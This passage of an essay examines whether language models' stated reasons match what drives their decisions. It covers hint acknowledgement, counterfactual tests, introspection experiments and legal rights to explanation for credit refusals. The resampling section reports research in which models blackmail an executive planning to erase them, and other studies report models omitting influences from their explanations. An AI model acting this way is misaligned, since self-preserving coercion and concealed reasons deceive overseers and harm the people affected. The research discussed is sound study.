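The models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules. Young cites a similar result on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

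These rates shouldn't be compared across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's test used more explicit hints and probably more lenient grading. Grading the same responses by a second method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models can give different answers to identical prompts, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change.

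These figures all concern the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The answer, which may be all a user reads, is much less informative. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 models. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They had three small models answer the same questions many times. One model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its attempts would have about the same chance, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 89%. So the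 model can report the hint, but someone who receives a single explanation will usually not learn about it. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

### Predicting altered cases from an explanation

Tests with hints also become less useful as models improve, because fewer hints mislead capable models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a test that doesn't mislead the model. They argue that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

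One task was to judge whether a patient has heart disease. Suppose a model answers "no" for a 45-year-old man. The observer, another language model, must predict the answer for a 65-year-old man whose file is otherwise the same. Knowing only the first answer, it might predict another "no". If the model's explanation cites the first man's age as strong evidence against heart disease, the observer has grounds to predict "yes". If the model then answers "yes", the explanation was useful. An explanation that mentioned only the first man's normal cholesterol would have encouraged the wrong prediction.

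Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real records. Every model's explanations helped an observer predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied at random. An observer that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the model's explanations.

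Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers who read them made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A preference for saving women would explain both choices, while the stated principle explains only the first. But chance could also explain a single pair of answers.

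This test measures average usefulness, so it can't show that any particular explanation is correct. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a check for individual cases. The researchers ask the model for a small edit to the input that would reverse its answer, then make the edit and see whether the answer changes.

Both tests, like the tests with hints, change what the model reads. They can show that a patient's age or a professor's opinion affected an answer, which is an input counterfactual. They don't show whether the model had a belief about the patient's heart and would have answered differently if that belief had been different.

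### Did a written reason affect the decision?

Researchers can change a model's written reasoning while keeping the input the same. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do this by resampling in *Thought Branches*. They keep the reasoning up to a certain sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the decisions it reaches with and without that sentence. The model writes every continuation itself, so the new text fits what came before. Inserting sentences written by people or other models had smaller and less reliable effects.

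They applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant at a company learns from its emails that an executive will erase it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such a statement appears to describe the desire behind the blackmail.

Removing a sentence once may not be enough, because the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped appearing. In the four models they tested, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten him with exposure, had a larger effect.

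Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalizations. The evidence supports this for the sentences themselves, but deleting a sentence about a desire doesn't remove the desire, just as tearing a page out of a diary doesn't change what its writer wants. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's activations may contain things its text doesn't, but reply that in complicated situations a model usually has to write down its goals to use them. That reply may weaken over time, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

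Resampling also shows how a hint can affect a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues collected 40 pieces of reasoning in which a model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They gave the same model the opening sentences of each, without the hint, and let it finish. The more of the earlier reasoning it received, the more often it chose the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced which facts the model recalled and how readily it reconsidered. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

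They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affected which considerations the model wrote down, and those considerations then affected its answer.

Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé. Sentences in the model's reasoning that described a candidate as overqualified made a rejection more likely. The sentences in its reasoning also differed between names that suggested a Black woman and names that suggested a White man. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the pattern was statistically clear for only five of the eight résumés. So a model could correctly report that it rejected a candidate for being overqualified and still leave out that the candidate's name had made it more likely to reach that conclusion.

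### Can a model detect a planted state?

A self-report counts as introspection only if the state it describes caused the report. A model that calls itself a neural network is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the report be accurate and that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must also not have inferred the state from its own output, and it must internally represent being in that state. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

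To test this, Lindsey plants a concept in the model's activations. He records the activations when the model reads "Tell me about dust", subtracts the average for similar requests about other words, and adds the difference to the activations in a new conversation. In that conversation, he tells the model that he may have planted a thought and asks whether it detects one. Asking what the model was thinking about would be a weaker test, because a planted concept could make it say "dust" without any awareness of its own state.

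At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could give the concept away. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. The lack of false alarms matters because a model could otherwise succeed by guessing. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, researchers tell the model that half of the trials are controls, so a model that always said yes would be right about half the time. Lindsey also found that the planted concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. Models not trained as assistants had detection rates no higher than their false-alarm rates.

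The ability is narrow. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even when a model named the right concept, it often added details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report its reasons. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. It replied that the word was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the word, it accepted the word as intentional. Its report of its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The second answer was still wrong, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

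Models can also be wrong about how they reach an answer. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. People usually explain addition this way, so the model could have learned the explanation from text and learned to calculate separately, through practice.

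### How the errors compare with people's

Some of the mistakes closely resemble people's. Turpin's models favored the first option without mentioning its position, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favored the right-most stockings but denied that position had mattered. The shoppers cited qualities that usually make stockings good, and Claude described how people usually add. The study of rental homes found that people also tend to know which factors mattered to them better than how they combined those factors.

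Mayne and colleagues also compared models' explanations with an outsider's, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with observers' guesses. They grouped the models into families, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful for prediction in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Much of what makes a model's explanation useful is therefore available to an outsider, though a little seems to come from the model itself.

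It is harder to find a human parallel for the gap between a model's reasoning and its answer. Participants in choice blindness experiments may have noticed swaps they didn't mention, but researchers had to infer this from measurements of their pupils. When a model's final answer leaves out a factor, researchers can often read it in the reasoning a few lines above, so showing users the reasoning would reveal many omissions.

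### What a false report shows

A false report doesn't show that the system had no reason. On Davidson's account, whether it had one depends on what caused the action, not on what the agent says afterwards. If a professor's hint leads a model to conclude that the answer is B, and it chooses B because of that conclusion, the conclusion explains the choice even if the model never mentions the professor. The hint explains how the model reached that conclusion.

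The blackmail statements are a different kind of error. If the resampling results are correct, the model named a desire that didn't lead to the decision. Another desire may have led to it, or the model may have continued a familiar kind of story without wanting anything. We can't tell which of these happened just by showing that the stated reason is false.

False reports matter more on the view that Kietzmann draws from Anscombe, which identifies the reason an agent acted on by what the agent knows about the action without observing itself. If a model's answers to "Why?" never came from such knowledge, we would have no basis on this view for saying that it acted for one reason rather than another. The planting experiments suggest that a model's reports sometimes do depend on its internal states, but they mostly concern isolated concepts rather than reasons for decisions. Dispositionalists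 would take a middle position, since people who believe something are usually disposed to say so, and a model that lacks this disposition fits the pattern of belief less fully.

A true report doesn't show that the system had a reason either. A programmer could make the loan formula print "refused because of one missed payment" whenever removing that payment would reverse the decision. The statement would always be true, and a reader could use it to predict other decisions. But the program would print it without having any belief about whether the applicant would repay.

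## What should people affected by an automated decision be told?

A refused applicant may need the sentence a program prints, even if the program believes nothing, depending on what she wants to do with it. The applicant in the scoring example had an income of 40,000 and one missed payment, and scored 1.2 when she needed 1.5. She might want to contest the refusal, get a loan later, hold someone responsible, or predict the lender's future decisions.

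### One refusal, four uses for an explanation

To contest the refusal, she has to know which facts counted against her, because any of them could be wrong. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, a causal account that mentions it lets her get the file corrected, but an input counterfactual might not. "You would have been approved with an income of 46,000" is true, and by the measure used earlier it describes the smallest change that would have got her the loan, but it doesn't prompt her to check her payment record. She also needs to know the normative reasons for counting a fact at all. If the payment was hers and the lender says that people who miss payments default more often, she can reply that it was late only because of a fault at her bank.

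If she plans to apply again, the figure of 46,000 is more useful. She can't undo a missed payment, but she may be able to earn more. The counterfactual assumes that everything else in her file stays the same, but other facts may change too. If she reaches 46,000 by changing jobs, a system that also scored length of employment might give her a lower score for being new in the job. The lender could also change its formula before she reapplies. Good advice therefore covers only facts she can change and includes how long it will remain valid.

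Nobody can blame a formula, so an applicant who wants to hold someone responsible has to ask about people. She might ask why the credit manager set the cut-off at 1.5, or why nobody checked whose payment it was. The manager would explain his choice by giving his reasons, such as that he wanted fewer defaults and thought a higher cut-off would achieve this. She would also need a causal account of how his choice, or a clerk's mistake, led to her application being refused.

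The most useful fact for predicting later decisions is that one missed payment takes off 0.8 points, as much as 16,000 of income adds. She can use that and the cut-off to work out that her brother, who earns 60,000 and has missed two payments, would score 1.4 and be refused too. If the lender used a language model, there might be no such formula. A statement of what the model believes and aims at could then be the shortest guide to its decisions, provided someone had tested how well the statement predicts them.

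| Her purpose | Motivating reason | Normative reason | Input counterfactual | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting the refusal | Only if she alleges prejudice or bad faith | Needed | Helpful, but may omit the fact in dispute | Needed |
| Getting a loan later | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, about facts she can change | Helps show whether the advice will last |
| Holding someone responsible | Needed, from the people involved | Needed to judge their reasons | Rarely enough | Needed to link their choices to the refusal |
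| Predicting later decisions | Useful if the decision-maker has one | Not needed | Covers only similar files | Needed |

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Some philosophers think that the demand for explanations is a mistake. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that an effective explanation has to give a motivating reason, which the usual tools for explaining opaque models can't do. In their example, an opaque model rejects Steve's loan application. LIME, the tool that exposed the wolf classifier, would explain the rejection with a linear model that fits only cases near Steve's, just as a straight line fits a curve only near the point where they touch. For another applicant, Stacey, the linear model would have different weights, and neither set of weights describes what the opaque model computes.

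A justification, by contrast, needs only normative reasons. Babic and colleagues point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Clinical trials and regulators make that trust reasonable. Understanding a system can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it penalizes patients who drive red sports cars. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can readily understand it.

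This is a sensible way to decide whether a lender should use a system, but it leaves a problem for the individual applicant. Suppose the model refused her because of her ethnicity, although her missed payment would have been a good ground for refusing. The refusal still wrongs her, even though there is a normative reason for it. The justification therefore has to cover the factors the system actually used, and identifying them requires a causal account. The organ example supports this, since nobody could object to the rule about sports cars without knowing it existed.

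But Babic and colleagues are right that she doesn't need the model's motivating reason. If changing only her recorded ethnicity would have changed the result, she has strong grounds for complaint, whether or not the model had a motive for treating her differently.

### Should machines meet a stricter standard than people?

John Zerilli, who attributed beliefs to the parole network, and his colleagues had earlier argued that critics of opaque machines apply a double standard. "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making" (2018) points out that unspoken hunches shape many human decisions and that people often misidentify their own motives. They thought we should accept the same kind of brief explanation from a machine as from a person, and not insist on a full account of its inner workings.

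A related argument is that accuracy is enough. On this view, if an opaque system makes better diagnoses than one doctors can understand, insisting on the understandable one harms patients. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, attributes versions of this argument to several philosophers, most of them writing about medicine.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that a complete list of a network's weights would be a useless explanation, and that no official could provide the equivalent. But people and machines may not both meet the same standard. People in the study of rental homes often met it, but a machine's explanation has to be tested separately. There are also practical reasons to ask more of machines. An engineer can rerun an application with one fact changed, which nobody can do reliably with a loan officer who remembers the first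 version. One faulty model may also decide far more applications than one prejudiced officer.

The philosopher Uwe Peters replied differently in 2022. He argued that people who give reasons commit themselves to acting on them later, so a reason that was false of one decision can become true of later ones. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience will face criticism if she soon accepts someone equally inexperienced, so she has a motive to make her later decisions match what she said. Peters finds support for this in choice blindness experiments. People who had defended a face they hadn't picked tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In a similar experiment on political opinions, people a week later still held the views they had defended by mistake, especially if they had given reasons for them.

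An explanation tool attached to a scoring system has no such effect. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, with a tool that wrongly gives age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. This mismatch will continue until a programmer notices it. Forcing the model's decisions to match the tool's explanations would make the model pointless, because the tool could then make the decisions alone.

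Peters claims only that this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent than automated ones. Part of his evidence is that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons. That is weak evidence about lending, because a refused applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the officer lent to someone else with the same record. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where people check each other's decisions, as doctors and judges do. He accepts that a later commitment can't change what caused an earlier decision, so it is more useful for predicting the officer's next decision than for contesting her last one.

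His contrast is less clear for systems that can read their own explanations. If a lending assistant built on a language model writes that it refused an applicant because of her short-term contract, that sentence becomes part of the model's input and may affect how the assistant treats the next applicant in the same conversation. The sentence doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the lender stores it. A lender could keep a file of stated reasons, supply the relevant ones with each application, and have a second model flag any decision that departs from them.

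An engineer could test whether the stored reasons affected decisions by submitting the same applications with and without them. The best test cases would be ones where the stored reason favors one decision and the rest of the file favors the other, since the assistant might repeat the reason in its letters but decide as it did before. If the decisions changed, Peters's contrast would no longer hold for that system, at least for prediction. The commitment would still belong to the lender, which could delete the file at any time.

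Binding a system to its explanations could also do harm. Suppose the applicant's name influenced the refusal, but the assistant cited her short-term contract because that sounded reasonable. Storing this explanation as a rule would hurt applicants on short-term contracts without removing the effect of names. Lenders should therefore check that an explanation reflects what actually influenced the decision before storing it.

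### The person who answers for the decision

Many organizations use a model only to advise a person who makes the final decision. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this person often needs a reason explanation of the model's recommendation. The paper begins with what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Suppose a fully automated hiring system ranks a woman called April last because she is Black and female. April could blame a manager who did this, but if the system did it and nobody could have foreseen it, there may be no one to blame. Baum and colleagues want someone to be answerable, partly because the prospect of blame makes people more careful and partly out of justice to April. But putting a manager in charge of the final decision closes the gap only if he knows enough about what he is approving.

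The need is clearest when the person and the model disagree. Suppose the model recommends refusing the loan applicant, but the officer who has met her would lend. If the officer sees only a score of 1.2, she can't tell whether it reflects something she overlooked. If she learns that the missed payment lowered the score, she can combine this with information the model lacks, such as the bank's admission that its own error caused the payment to fail. Baum and colleagues mention a case like this, in which a recommendation is the best one given the system's information but terrible given the system's and the person's information combined. Without access to the system's information, the person can't work this out and doesn't seem to deserve blame for following the advice.

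The officer needs a consideration she can weigh. A model can supply one without having acted on a reason, much as black clouds give people a reason to expect rain. If the officer accepts that the missed payment counts against lending and refuses the loan because of it, we can truly explain the refusal by citing her reason.

This works only if she makes the decision herself. Buijsman reviews evidence that people often use advice from machines badly. In one study, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they kept their own first answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those advised by an 85% accurate system did worse than those advised by a 75% accurate one, and spent less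 time on the task. A loan officer who always follows the model's recommendation could list the model's factors when someone asks why she refused a loan, but her actual reason was that the model recommended refusal. Buijsman recommends giving AI supporting roles that leave people able to explain the final decision without referring to the system.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explaining machine decisions to the public does what lawyers expect giving reasons to do. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: making decisions better and fairer, helping people challenge them, respecting the autonomy of everyone involved, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Most of these depend on how the duty to give reasons affects a human decision-maker. A judge who has to write down her reasons will think more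 carefully, but adding an explanation to a program's output doesn't improve the formula that produced it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations of machine decisions are well suited only to strengthening authority.

That conclusion is too pessimistic about challenges to decisions, since an applicant who learns that someone else's missed payment is on her file can have it removed. A duty to explain can also influence those who choose the system. A lender that has to tell applicants it marked them down for their postcode may stop using postcodes. The worry about authority is harder to dismiss, because an explanation can make a decision more acceptable without telling anyone what produced it.

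### Explanations that satisfy because they sound psychological

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines which explanations people find satisfying. In the study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and wrote about a blue car's behavior. The requests included explaining why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal, explaining how the scene influenced it, and describing changes that would have made it act differently, which produces input counterfactuals. A separate group of 382 people rated the resulting 986 explanations, five to seven times each. The table compares the first two kinds with counterfactuals, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

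| What the request asked for | Difference in quality | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Mechanism | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

Quality combined ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation was, and trust was a rating of how far the explanation helped the rater judge when to trust the car. All ratings were on five-point scales. A difference of 0.09 is small whether it is in points or in standard deviations, and asking about purpose worked no better than asking about mechanism. But whatever the writers had been asked, people gave higher ratings to explanations that they thought referred more to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted quality and trust better than any other feature the researchers measured. It made no difference whether the writers had been describing a self-driving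 car or an ordinary one.

The design may have favored explanations by purpose. The writers knew where the car was going but the raters did not, so an explanation that mentioned the destination also gave the raters new information. The result also may not apply to loans, because a credit formula is less like a car in traffic than like the simple program used in earlier experiments that Gyevnar and colleagues cite. That program judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations of its decisions.

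The scenes were also animations, so nobody could compare the explanations with how a real driving system works. The ratings measure what people like to hear, which may differ from what is true. Suppose one letter tells the refused applicant, "We were concerned that you might find the repayments difficult." Another says, "One missed payment lowered your score by 0.8, and you were 0.3 short." The first may well be more satisfying, but it also invites the false expectations that worried Graff. The applicant might write a letter about her plans when she should be checking her payment record. Language models can write the first kind of letter for any refusal, and their accounts of their own reasons often don't match what produced their answers.

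Peters adds that people learn to trust those who give reasons because such people usually try to stand by those reasons. A machine that gives reasons may get the same trust without trying to stand by them. Páez, in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, warns that features that make a robot's mind seem easier to read can hide the factors that determine its decisions. He also finds little evidence that such features increase trust. He cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that people's trust in robots depended mostly on how well the robots performed.

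Lenders could avoid this problem by testing what applicants can do after reading an explanation. They could put a mistake in a practice file and see whether applicants find it, or change the income in the file and see whether applicants can predict the new decision. If applicants like an explanation but can do neither task after reading it, the explanation has failed at most of the purposes it might serve.

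### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so the current text may now differ from this description.

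The leading judgment on what applicants can demand is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain facts about her equally.

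The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. If the agency's real assessment differed from what it had told her, it had to explain how it had reached the real one. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

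The Court also remarked that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a qualified endorsement of input counterfactuals. If the loan applicant were told only "You would have been approved with an income of 46,000", they would not learn what other data the lender used, such as missed payments. A list of the scored facts, with the effect of changing each one, would come closer to what the Court described.

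The right of access has limits. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports a ruling of 19 March 2026 that a company may refuse an access request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't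 already provide the same right.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that date alone. But it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before then. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by that date unless the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender with an older scoring system might therefore owe her nothing under Article 86 even in 2028. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization, calls for EU guidelines to make explanations useful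 in practice and to connect them with enforcement.

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. For decisions made by a scoring system, the regulation's official commentary suggests one way to find the reasons, which is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it.

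| | Income | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for people who just passed | 1.9 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| The applicant | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Difference | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

If these were the averages, the notice would cite her missed payment, because she did slightly better than the others on income. Yet the smallest change that would have got her the loan was a higher income. Both statements are true, and she could use the notice to find the mistake in her file and the counterfactual to see what to aim for.

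The calculation produces a "reason" without reference to a belief or a desire. The commentary says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The loan officer's colleague with the printed card could fill in the American notice correctly. The Court of Justice similarly wants people to understand the reasons for an automated decision, and asks for the procedure, the principles and the data. All these laws place the duty on the organization that makes or uses the assessment, and none of them requires the system to have had a view of the applicant.
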